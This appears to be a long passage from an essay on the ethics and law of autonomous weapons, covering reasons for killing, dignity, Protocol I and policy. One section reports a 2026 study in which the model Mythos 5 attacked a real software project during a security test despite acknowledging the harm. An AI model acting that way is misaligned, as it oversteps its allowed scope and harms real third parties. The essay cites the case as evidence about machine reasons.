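Fear and anger can make soldiers misjudge other people. Guarini and Bello treat a soldier's emotions as a way of reading others, but a terrified soldier who relies on his own feelings may conclude that everyone is a threat. Even calm people misread faces. Heller cites research in which they often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for anger.

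The studies do not show that a machine would do better, because none of them tested one on the same scenes. Students looking at pictures are also in a different situation from soldiers on a street. The Norwegian result may have more to do with obedience than with recognition, and a weapon would have carried out the order too unless someone had designed it not to. A fair comparison would put tired soldiers and a dusty, damaged robot through the same exercise and count the mistakes of each.

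Human Rights Watch forecasts that weapons will probably never read people as well as people do, but results on written tests have made that forecast less safe. Critics have a better answer, which is that machines can inherit human errors. If the people who labelled the training images wrongly saw guns in the hands of men in robes, the network will learn the same error. An exhausted recruit's mistake is also confined to one checkpoint, whereas a thousand weapons running the same software may all make the same mistake until somebody notices.

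The roboticist Noel Sharkey accepted that soldiers reason badly in some situations, but wanted armies to spend money on better training and monitoring instead of on robots. Heller doubts that this would work, because warning people about their biases rarely helps, and in a realistic simulation of air defence at sea, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller would rather have people make their decisions before the battle, when they choose the type of target and check that the weapon can recognise it. They would be rested and calm then, but they would not see what happens in the battle, so the weapon would still have to recognise that a woman running is a mother chasing her children.

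### Detecting fear and being moved by it

Human Rights Watch wrote of a soldier who could "identify with" the mother's fear. This might mean that he recognises what she feels, or that he shares it and therefore wants to spare her. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A torturer has to recognise fear to exploit it, and a person overcome with sympathy may be wrong about what someone else is feeling. Being moved by another person's fear is an inner-state capacity, while detecting it may only require producing the right results.

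The rule of distinction requires at most the ability to detect what people intend and feel. A soldier who realises that the children are playing, and holds his fire only because the rules forbid shooting civilians, has obeyed the law completely. A weapon that detected the same thing and applied the same rule would also have complied completely. If a weapon detected the mother's fear and fired anyway, the fault would lie in how its designers had set it to respond, and they could correct that without giving it any sympathy.

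Compassion might still make a soldier better at telling civilians from fighters, because a soldier who dreads killing a child may look twice before he decides what he is looking at. Heller denies that compassion does much to protect civilians from mistakes, and cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A soldier who has already mistaken a civilian for a fighter won't pity him as a civilian, but some misidentifications happen because nobody looked twice. An army could try to get the same benefit by making its autonomous weapons wait for more information. Heller expects them to wait longer than soldiers do because they have no instinct for self-preservation. But how long they wait would depend on the army, which may not want to lose an expensive robot or the soldiers near it.

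Compassion can also lead soldiers to spare people whom they have correctly identified as enemies. Heller takes an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, set at Anzio in the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead. Their sergeant thought they should have shot him, since he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man may have gone on to kill others. The soldiers knew he was an enemy, and the law allowed them to shoot. A machine that could recognise people perfectly would have had the same information, and would have fired unless it had some reason to spare him.

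## Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

The British soldiers at Anzio let the German live because they saw something about him, perhaps how much he was enjoying the spring weather, as a reason not to shoot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a machine cannot see anything as a reason. Their argument about rules was that an autonomous weapon would make moral mistakes, but this second argument applies even to a weapon that makes none and always chooses the targets a good soldier would.

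### The racist and the sociopath

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should kill in war only for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs something like beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons have nothing of the kind.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is something wrong with using it to kill.

Premise 1 extends an old idea from just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight. A state needs a just cause for war, such as defending itself against an invasion, and it must also fight *because* of that cause, a condition called right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply this condition to each soldier's decisions to kill, and cite Augustine and Aquinas in support.

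Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a man who hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and would like to murder them. A neighbouring state, whose people mostly belong to that group, then invades his country. He joins the army and kills many of the invaders. He never breaks the rules of distinction and proportionality, but he kills out of hatred. They use this case to show that bad motives can make killing objectionable even when every target is legitimate.

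A machine doesn't hate anyone, so they add the case of a sociopath who fights in the same kind of war. In the story as Dombrovszki quotes it, this man gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he doesn't see the harm an act would do as a reason against it. He may have enlisted because he loves following orders. He is good at killing because the harm doesn't move him, and he follows the rules. The case is meant to show that acting without moral reasons is troubling even when there are no bad ones, and that anyone who would object to sending this man to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon.

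Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, because they are hard to screen out. They think a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war would be quite different, and that deploying an army of autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy.

An avalanche kills people for no reason, but it does not violate any moral requirement, because moral requirements do not apply to avalanches. If a weapon is equally mindless, premise 1 does not apply to it either. The wrong would then have to lie in people handing the killing over to something that cannot have the right reasons. The two soldiers are therefore most useful as examples of whom a commander may send.

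### An objection that lives can outweigh

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim that there is always a strong moral reason against letting such weapons make life-and-death decisions, but that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They do not call for an absolute ban, nor do they say how many lives the weapons would have to save to outweigh the objection. In the invented example of soldiers and a machine facing a thousand decisions, the machine wrongly killed 20 fewer people, and someone could accept the objection but think that saving those people mattered more. The objection matters most when machines and soldiers would do about equally well.

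Landmines are a difficult case for Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. An ordinary landmine may kill anyone who steps on it. Suppose engineers made one that could tell soldiers from children and exploded only under soldiers. The three philosophers concede that their argument counts against the new mine but not the old one, since only the new mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They add that we would have to weigh this objection against the moral improvement of sparing civilians. Weighing the two seems sensible, but it is strange that a mechanism for sparing children should count against a mine at all. If the mine has no mind, the mechanism seems to be a safety feature rather than a choice made without conscience.

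Driverless cars may also have to make deadly choices, such as which of two pedestrians to hit when there is no time to stop. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people build these cars for peaceful purposes and that the cars would rarely make deadly choices, while autonomous weapons would make them all the time. Dombrovszki thinks neither difference is enough. He argues that the comparison should count only accidental killings of non-combatants, because combatants are legitimate targets, and that by this measure cars and weapons differ only slightly.

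This does not address the objection that killing even a legitimate target requires the right reasons. But Dombrovszki has a stronger argument about purposes. He points out that an army may use autonomous weapons to protect civilians and end a just war sooner. If the good purposes of a car's makers can make up for its lack of reasons, an army's good purposes might do the same for a weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say they would not be very worried if their argument did rule out driverless cars, because any machine that makes such serious decisions should have to meet a high standard.

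### Do motives make an act wrong?

Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, argues that premise 1 confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. Mill made a similar distinction when he wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. We may admire the rescuer less if he wants the money, but we still think he should save the person. Likewise, if the racist soldier is the only person who can stop an attack on a village, he ought to stop it, and his commander ought to let him.

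Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that a motive can change what kind of act someone performs. They borrow an example in which a man gives Mary flowers. The act is generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he only wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Similarly, the racist might be doing something worse than defending his country, even though he fires the same shots as everyone else.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The man's motive matters to Mary because a gift normally expresses an attitude towards its recipient, and she would be right to feel used. Soldiers do not usually shoot at an enemy to express anything to him. The enemy might reasonably resent the racist soldier's hatred, but it is less clear that the hatred affects whether the soldier may shoot him.

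Wood thinks that reasons matter in decisions to kill, but only because they affect how people act. This would explain much of our reaction to the racist. The story stipulates that he follows the rules, but it is hard to believe that he would keep following them with prisoners in his charge and nobody watching. A commander with other soldiers available would be wise to send one of them instead. To test premise 1, we have to imagine a commander who *knows* that the racist will behave exactly like the others. Sending him may still seem wrong, but perhaps only because it gives him the chance to do what he has always wanted. The machine resembles the sociopath, who has no such wish, rather than the racist.

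Even if motives matter in themselves, they may be a reason to prefer machines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, grant that the objection "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they say, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that weapons that cannot act for wrong reasons are preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably but not certainly act for right ones. On this view, a concern about motives favours soldiers only if the soldiers are ideal. Heller makes a similar complaint, that critics compare machines with idealised humans.

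Whether machines are preferable to soldiers depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. Suppose that soldiers act for the right reasons in 70 of every 100 killings and out of hatred or revenge in the other 30. If killing for no reason is neutral, machines are preferable only if a wrong reason is more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a right reason is good. If killing for no reason is bad, as the sociopath is meant to show, the wrong reasons would have to be even worse. Nobody has a good way of measuring this, but on this calculation a few bad soldiers are not enough to settle the comparison.

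Many soldiers also act for reasons that are neither noble nor hateful. They fire because someone ordered them to, or because their friends are in danger. If an order that a soldier trusts is lawful is reason enough to fire, the reasons that justify the killing may belong mainly to the person who gave the order.

### The reasons of designers and commanders

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that the weapons of the near future "inherit their goals from us" and quotes George Lucas's view that morality and legality belong to the whole system, including its people. Dombrovszki similarly argues that the military chain of command makes commanders responsible, so it may be enough for them to give their orders with the right intention.

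Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy the tanks in a valley because they are about to attack a town. The weapon finds a tank and destroys it. It has no reason of its own, but the commander has a good one. When the weapon reaches the next tank, the crew are climbing out with their hands up, and it holds its fire. The commander did not foresee this, but the engineers also had a good reason for designing the weapon to spare people who surrender.

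None of these people made a decision about that particular crew. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, wrote that each use of force against a person requires another human being to "decide afresh". But an artillery officer who shells a position does not decide separately about each person there, and often does not know how many there are. If a general reason for the attack is enough for the artillery officer, it is hard to see why the commander in the valley needs more.

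But a commander's reasons cannot explain everything a weapon might do. They explain the attack on the tank well, because the order was to destroy tanks in a certain valley. If the order were to secure a whole province over the next month, the weapon would have to choose its own targets and methods, and the commander's reasons would explain much less about why any particular person died. So this reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser works best for weapons with narrow tasks.

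Dombrovszki also says that autonomous weapons resemble the sociopath by design, because of what armies want from their machines. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it would be worse for an army to choose sociopaths deliberately than to fail to keep them out.

### Beliefs, desires and responding to reasons

Premises 2 and 3 depend on what it is to act for a reason. On one account, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together lead her to act. For example, a soldier fires at a tank because she wants to protect a town and believes the tank threatens it. On another account, she has to take some fact, such as the threat to the town, as counting in favour of firing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that artificial systems cannot have the attitudes that either account requires.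 Skerker and colleagues add that these attitudes probably require consciousness.

If Searle is right about intentionality, a weapon's program cannot give it beliefs about tanks, and premise 3 follows unless something else about the weapon gives it such beliefs. Functionalists may disagree, saying that an internal state functions as a belief if it tracks a tank's position and combines with a lasting goal to make the weapon steer towards the tank, and that the goal functions as a desire. Sparrow assumed that intelligent weapons would have beliefs and desires, at least in quotation marks, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that their argument directly opposes him on this.

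A machine can also respond to reasons in a weaker sense. If a weapon holds its fire because a child is standing beside the target, and would have fired had the child not been there, then the child's presence explains what the weapon did and is also a good moral reason for holding fire. We can say this without deciding whether the weapon believes anything.

To act for a moral reason, a machine must also respond to the right fact. The network that learned to respond to daylight might spare a man who surrendered at noon, but it would do so because of the daylight, not because he had surrendered. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare their view to Julia Markovits's theory that an act has moral worth when someone performs it for the reasons that make it right.

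But the sociopath responds to the right facts too. He counts the civilians near a target and holds his fire if there are too many, because those are his orders. If something is still wrong with sending him, then this thinner sense of acting for moral reasons is not enough. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need a stronger requirement, perhaps that the agent cares about the people he might kill, or at least understands why their lives matter. Caring is an inner-state capacity, so a weapon's record of correct choices could not show that the weapon cares.

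The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a more practical standard. It points out that robots will sometimes make mistakes, and argues that a useful military robot should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A robot that changed its behaviour when people blamed it for shooting too soon would be responding to a criticism of its choices. That would make it easier to correct, but the sociopath might learn the same way, since he wants to keep following orders well.

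A machine's statements about its reasons are also weak evidence of whether it acts for moral reasons. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a security test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model often acknowledged the harm when asked, but that telling it the target was a real person did not stop the attacks. So a model can state a good reason against doing something without that reason controlling what it does.

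The finding doesn't establish why this happened. Kumari adds that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, so it may have discounted what it was told rather than ignored a harm it took to be real. The finding also doesn't show that no machine can act on the reasons it gives. People often do things they admit are wrong, but we don't conclude that people never act for moral reasons. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Models clearly differ in what they do, but we can't tell from these figures whether the other three held back because of the harm.

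### Rights that soldiers give up

Because real soldiers often have poor motives, Skerker and colleagues base a new objection on the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, whether or not anyone uses it. They start by arguing that soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gains permission to attack them in return. This hypothetical agreement is a model of what soldiers owe one another, given that both sides have a duty to protect their own people.

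On this view, a soldier can give up that right only to someone who can have duties. That person must be able to distinguish moral rules from rules such as those for matching shirts and ties, and to appreciate the value of a human life. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this value from their own case, by caring about their plans and knowing that they will die. They argue that an autonomous weapon cannot do either. They consider it less able to learn the value of life than a sociopath, whose own life at least matters to him.

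They compare the officer who sends such a weapon to an accountant. A client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not permitted him to send them to another firm. Similarly, an enemy soldier has permitted the officer to attack him, but not to delegate the attack to a machine. The officer therefore wrongs him even if the machine follows every rule. A soldier with bad motives can still have this permission because he is able to act for moral reasons, even if he doesn't.

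It is hard to explain why an autonomous weapon is like the other firm. Skerker and colleagues agree that the soldier who fires a gun does the targeting, not the gun. They consider the objection that a simple weapon is only a tool, but one sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war must be a moral agent, to whom soldiers could give up their rights. They answer that a weapon might follow the rules well because it makes few factual mistakes and reacts quickly, and still have no moral understanding.

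That is plausible, but it does not show that the weapon rather than the officer does the targeting in the sense that matters. If the weapon has no intentions and does not understand what it is doing, it seems less like a second firm and more like software the accountant uses to read the papers. The client might want to know how reliable the software was, but she would not normally think he had shown her papers to somebody else.

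Soldiers might also have good reason to accept such weapons. Skerker and colleagues say the arrangement benefits soldiers by sparing them unnecessary suffering. A soldier who thinks he may have to surrender might prefer to face a machine that never shoots prisoners. Skerker and colleagues would reply that, however much he would gain, he cannot give up a right to a machine, because a machine cannot have duties. But he could give the officer permission to use the machine, unless there is some further reason why an attack must come from a being that understands it.

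### Human dignity

Many critics of autonomous weapons also appeal to human dignity. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that values come from sacrifices, and that robots have no notion of sacrifice, so they have no values of their own. They added that a robot without emotions does not realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, turns this into an argument: an autonomous weapon has no emotions, a killer without emotions kills disrespectfully, and killing someone disrespectfully is wrong.

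Dieter Birnbacher replies that it would make no difference to the victims of a bombing whether the attacker understood the value of their lives. Lim is not convinced, because people can suffer an indignity without feeling it. In *The Truman Show*, a man does not know that his whole life is a television programme, but its makers still seem to be humiliating him. If this is right, the critics do not have to show that a death caused by a machine feels any worse.

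Lim has three objections of his own:

- **Soldiers may not meet the standard.** Some people have little capacity for the relevant emotions, and those who do have it can hardly reflect on the value of life each time they fire. This is a strong objection to anyone who says that a respectful killer must *feel* the gravity of the act. It is weaker against Skerker and colleagues, who require only the capacity for moral reasons.
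- **Emotions can make soldiers less respectful.** In 2007 the gunner of an American helicopter in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun, and eleven unarmed people died. Lim cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the gunner's feelings affected what he saw. A soldier fighting for his life may also see the enemy as little more than an obstacle. The first point is about performance, so it does not help against an argument that already grants perfect performance, but the second is about attitudes and does.
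- **Machines might have emotions.** Lim sees no convincing theoretical reason why only biological systems could have them. This would limit the argument to machines without emotions, and an army that wanted to avoid it would have to build weapons that could suffer.

Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, draws on Immanuel Kant instead of on emotions. Kant thought that we must never treat people merely as a means, because they are rational beings who can set themselves moral rules and follow them. Ulgen explains that people have dignity because they can reason, and that they keep it even when they behave irrationally or do wrong. This makes the Kantian argument less vulnerable to Lim's point about soldiers in battle. A soldier who never stops to think is still capable of asking whether everyone could act on the rule he is following, whereas a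 weapon that got its goals from its makers has not chosen them in Kant's sense.

A weapon that cannot act for moral reasons is not a moral agent. It does not follow that its victims have been treated merely as a means, because Kant's rule applies to the people who make and use the weapon. An officer who chose it because it was better at recognising surrender would be taking the enemy's humanity seriously in at least one way. The Kantian has to show that handing the final choice to the weapon is disrespectful in itself, whatever the officer's reasons.

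The philosopher Leonard Kahn proposes a standard of respect that a machine might meet. Roughly, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from civilians, does not harm civilians intentionally, and keeps accidental harm to them as low as possible. Kahn concludes that armies should restrict autonomous weapons, but he does not support an absolute ban. Under his standard, respect depends on how people are treated, so someone who thinks respect is an attitude will object that he has left out the most important part. But we do not normally forbid soldiers to fight because they despise their enemies.

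Alex Leveringhaus, another philosopher, doubts that dignity separates autonomous weapons from older ones, since a shell or a cruise missile has no regard for its victims either. He is more concerned that these weapons replace human agency, because a person about to kill someone can still decide not to pull the trigger. At Anzio, the soldiers had the German in their sights as he enjoyed the spring weather, and they were free to let him go. An army could program a weapon to spare enemies who pose no immediate threat, and this might save more of them than soldiers' occasional mercy does. But whoever wrote that policy would have decided to spare them in advance, without seeing them.

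## Whether the law of war requires judgement or correct results

The law allowed the soldiers at Anzio to spare the German but did not oblige them to. It does oblige attackers to spare civilians and people who have surrendered, and we can read this obligation in two ways. On the *personal reading*, the law gives people the duty to verify their targets, weigh the expected harm and hold back if it is excessive, and a machine cannot do this for them however good its choices are. On the *conduct reading*, the law sets standards for attacks, and an army may meet them by any means that works.

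### The wording of the treaty

Additional Protocol I supports both readings. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm, and it describes these attacks without mentioning who makes them. Part of Article 57, however, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and "refrain from deciding" to launch an attack if they should expect it to cause excessive harm. It is hard to see how a machine that never decides anything could refrain from deciding. But the next part of the article is impersonal again. It says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and a missile that turned away by itself would seem to meet that requirement.

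If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 also requires attackers to treat them as one. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, thinks this shows the importance of human assessment. She cites *Blaškić*, an appeal judgment from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which limited the rule to "the expected conduct of a member of the military". The judgment is weak support for the personal reading, because the judges were contrasting what soldiers must do in battle with what prosecutors must prove in court, and did not discuss machines.

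A machine could use a confidence threshold as a substitute for doubt. If it fired only when it was at least 95% confident that someone was a fighter, and its confidence was accurate, up to one in twenty of the people it fired at could be civilians. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much, even for soldiers, so somebody would have to choose the machine's threshold.

The same tribunal provided the best-known test of proportionality when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonable person in the perpetrator's circumstances, who was fairly well informed and used that information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. One attack hit a crowd of about 200 people at a football match. Many soldiers were there, but the judges thought attacking such a crowd,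 which included numerous children, would clearly be excessive.

This test does not depend on how many people die. Firing the shells at the crowd would have been unlawful even if they had failed to explode. A commander who kills a family hiding in a cellar may have acted lawfully if nobody could have known they were there. So even on the conduct reading, "correct results" means choices that the available information supports.

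The reasonable person is imaginary, so a court could ask what such a person would have expected from a weapon's sensor data, without asking whether the weapon expected anything. But the weapon might detect a crowd that its distant commander does not know about. The attack could then be reasonable given the commander's information but not given the weapon's data. The *Galić* test refers to the perpetrator's circumstances, and the weapon is not a perpetrator. A supporter of the conduct reading could answer that the commander should have known how the weapon responds to crowds, and should not have launched it if it ignores them.

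### Duties that belong to people

The philosopher Peter Asaro defended the personal reading in 2012, arguing that the law of war imposes a duty to think about the people an attack may kill, and that a calculation does not fulfil this duty even if it gives the right answer. He compared killing in war to a trial. He thought a computer that gave verdicts as accurate as a judge's would still violate the defendant's right to due process, which includes a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. He also thought that adding a person would not be enough if that person had no time to consider each target.

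The comparison with a trial is only partly convincing. Defendants can speak, call witnesses and appeal, but the people in a building that an officer is about to bomb can do none of this and will probably never learn what the officer considered. The officer's deliberation protects them mainly by making a bad decision less likely, and a reliable machine might do that too.

Ulgen relies more on the wording of the treaties. Ulgen takes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to mean commanders and other superiors, and argues that an officer who merely operates an on/off switch does not exercise adequate control. Article 48, the basic rule of distinction, addresses the "parties to the conflict", and Ulgen concedes that a state might seem able to meet this duty with target-recognition software. Ulgen objects that this would be difficult where soldiers and civilians mix or where someone's status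 is ambiguous. This objection is about performance, so better software could answer it. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, adds that treaties on war often use personal pronouns and seem to presuppose that decision-makers are human.

In 1977 only people could plan an attack, so the drafters of these treaties could hardly have presupposed anything else. The pronouns are therefore weak evidence of what the drafters would have thought of a machine that could plan one.

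The personal reading also does not by itself rule out autonomous weapons, because a commander can verify, weigh and refrain before launching one. Whether that is enough depends partly on what counts as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean a single shot or a larger operation. If every shot is an attack, somebody has to judge every shot, but if sending a weapon into a valley for an hour is one attack, a single careful decision may cover it. A month's patrol could hardly count as one attack.

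### Standards that any means can meet

Heller argues that the people who choose an autonomous weapon's targeting rules, not the weapon itself, decide whom it kills, because the weapon only carries out those rules. He thinks the legally relevant question is whether the weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and he notes that most critics who worry about the weapons' consequences accept that comparison.

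He also argues that the law could require an army to use such weapons. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Heller thinks a state that could reduce civilian deaths by sending a machine instead of soldiers would have to send it. This may be too strong, because the article requires feasible precautions, which armies usually take to mean choosing well among the weapons they have, not buying better ones. But a commander who could send either a machine or soldiers and chose the option that killed more civilians would need a good reason.

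Surrender is a useful case for Heller because the law protects soldiers who clearly *express* an intention to surrender, not those who merely have one. Besides raised hands and white flags, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol mentions waggling an aircraft's wings and lowering a ship's flag as signs of surrender. An attacker who suspects a trick must still hold his fire until the other soldier does something hostile. Heller adds that soldiers cannot be very good at detecting false surrenders, because their enemies would otherwise have stopped attempting them long ago.

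Heller treats the signs of surrender as a short list that a machine could learn to recognise. But other signs can count too, and Article 41 protects anyone whom an attacker "in the circumstances, should" recognise as out of the fight. This can make the conduct reading very demanding. A weapon would fall below the standard if it missed an unusual gesture that a competent soldier would have understood, and an army could not excuse it by pointing out that the gesture was missing from the training data.

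The lawyer Elliot Winter took a middle position in 2020. He thought machines could already observe at least as well as people and recognise objects as well, but still lacked the judgement that distinction needs. Heller repeats Winter's example of a Chinese system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Such a system might learn to identify a uniform but be unable to tell whether the teenager wearing it is a soldier or a civilian who has borrowed his brother's jacket.

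Winter's conclusion was about the machines of the time, so better machines can overturn it. The best language models, which run in data centres, have since done well on a written test of the law of war, but small models of the kind that might fit on a weapon such as a drone did badly. His conclusion is therefore better supported for the small models.

### Five unlawful attacks or two

Suppose that human crews would make 50 unlawful attacks over 1,000 missions, and that an autonomous machine would make 20 on the same missions. All figures in this example are invented.

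On the conduct reading, the machine complies with the law better than the crews do. Its 20 unlawful attacks still count as violations, but an army that cares about the law has a strong reason to use the machine. On the personal reading, we also have to ask whether anybody made the judgements the law requires. If nobody did, the army failed in its duty on all 1,000 missions, including the 980 on which the machine did nothing that would have been unlawful for a crew.

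That is hard to accept when we think about the victims of the 30 extra unlawful attacks the crews would make. Asaro answered that a machine this good could advise people instead of replacing them. This works if the crews have time to consider the advice and use it well. If they approve whatever the machine suggests, their judgement is a formality, and if they often overrule it, some of their old mistakes will return.

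The comparison changes if the machine's errors come together in unfamiliar settings, such as a city unlike any in its training data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 missions take place in such settings:

| Setting | Missions | Unlawful attacks by crews | Unlawful attacks by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 45 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

The machine's average is still two unlawful attacks in a hundred missions, but in unfamiliar settings it makes 18 in a hundred, while the crews make five. If the fighting moves and half of the next 1,000 missions are in unfamiliar settings, the crews will make 50 unlawful attacks again, but the machine will make about 91. The machine makes more unlawful attacks than the crews once more than about 27% of missions are in unfamiliar settings.

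An army could send the machine to familiar places and crews everywhere else. Over the original 1,000 missions, this would lead to 2 + 5 = 7 unlawful attacks, far fewer than using only crews or only machines. But somebody has to notice when a place has become unfamiliar, and the machine's confidence level may be no lower there. So even the conduct reading can strongly support human judgement about where to use a machine. A commander who knew about the 18% error rate and sent the machine into the city anyway could hardly claim to have taken all feasible precautions.

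Human errors also cluster, for example when crews are exhausted. But armies have long experience of tired soldiers and some idea of when to rest them, while they have much less experience of what causes errors in a new machine.

### Missiles, warships and a town

How much judgement a weapon needs during an attack depends on its task. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. The missile has nobody inside and cannot surrender, so the crew can make most of the necessary judgements when they switch the system on and choose which part of the sky to cover. But Lundgren and Wood point out that debris from an intercepted target can fall on inhabited areas, so a system that raises few questions of proportionality at sea may raise more over a city.

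A defender can also mistake an airliner for a threat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision, so the disaster is a better argument for reliable identification than for human approval.

Enemy warships are easier to tell from civilian objects than most targets are. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) classes them, with tanks, missiles and military radars, as military objectives "by nature". It contrasts them with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a legitimate target while the army is using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. A warship does not change use so quickly, but its crew can surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the shape of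 the hull will not detect that they have lowered the flag. The commander using the weapon would also have to consider whether a hospital ship or fishing boats might enter the area.

A machine patrolling a town would need much more judgement. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and has the purpose of supporting one side against the other. Someone digging beside a road at night might be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe. The commander cannot settle such cases before the patrol leaves, because nobody knows yet what the machine will encounter.

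Saxon argues that people must make the complex decisions in which military necessity conflicts with humanity, but need not be involved in gathering information or in close-quarters combat, where behaviour is more automatic and instinctive. A patrol might face both kinds of decision within seconds. Returning fire at a gunman in a doorway may be instinctive, but it becomes a question of proportionality if there are children behind him. A machine that handled only the instinctive decisions would have to detect when a situation required a person to decide.

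### Machines that can only hold their fire

Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, propose a much less ambitious use of AI. People would choose targets in the usual way, and software on the weapon would look for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and basic signs of surrender. The software would call off the attack if it unexpectedly found one of these, but it could never start an attack. They call this minimally just AI, or "MinAI", and contrast it with systems such as Arkin's ethical governor, which must also work out which attacks are permissible.

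They have in mind disasters such as a missile strike on a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived. Recognising a red cross or a train is far easier than deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

The proposal is attractive whether the law requires judgement or correct results. If the software stopped three of the five unlawful attacks that crews make in every hundred missions, two would remain, the same number as with the autonomous machine, and a person would still have decided on every attack. But it might stop far fewer, because most civilians carry no emblem and are not near a hospital. The software would not protect a family whose house a crew had mistaken for a command post.

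One objection is that enemies would paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Scholz and Galliott reply that this would be perfidy, and that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Because the software reacts only to *unexpected* signs, planners who had established that an emblem was false could go ahead with an attack. Software can also misread a genuine sign. Researchers once put markings on stop signs that made a program classify them as speed limit signs. A later test found that standard detection programs still recognised the signs, but Scholz and Galliott accept that the problem needs more research.

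Holding fire can do harm, since a defensive system that wrongly aborts may let a missile through. Crews might also check their targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Scholz and Galliott similarly worry that more ambitious systems could weaken people's moral decision-making over time.

### How current policy words the requirement

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The word "appropriate" makes sense because the tasks differ so much. A missile defence system, for example, could not wait for approval. But the word also leaves the department to decide how much judgement a patrol in a town would need.

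The ICRC's working paper proposes firmer limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. Missile defences and attacks on warships could therefore continue, with human control, but a machine could not patrol a town looking for people to shoot. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A machine with a very good record could weaken that argument, but it would not address the ICRC's other concern, that police forces, armed groups and criminals might get hold of such weapons and misuse them.

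The United Nations expert group on these weapons spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the report as requiring control and human judgement "to ensure compliance" with the law that applies in armed conflict.

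This wording fits both readings. If human judgement is only a means of ensuring compliance, a machine that complied equally well without it would remove the reason for the requirement, but no machine could do so if human judgement is itself part of complying with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the group adopted the report that it understood the references to judgement to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that Washington had sought flexibility over human judgement.

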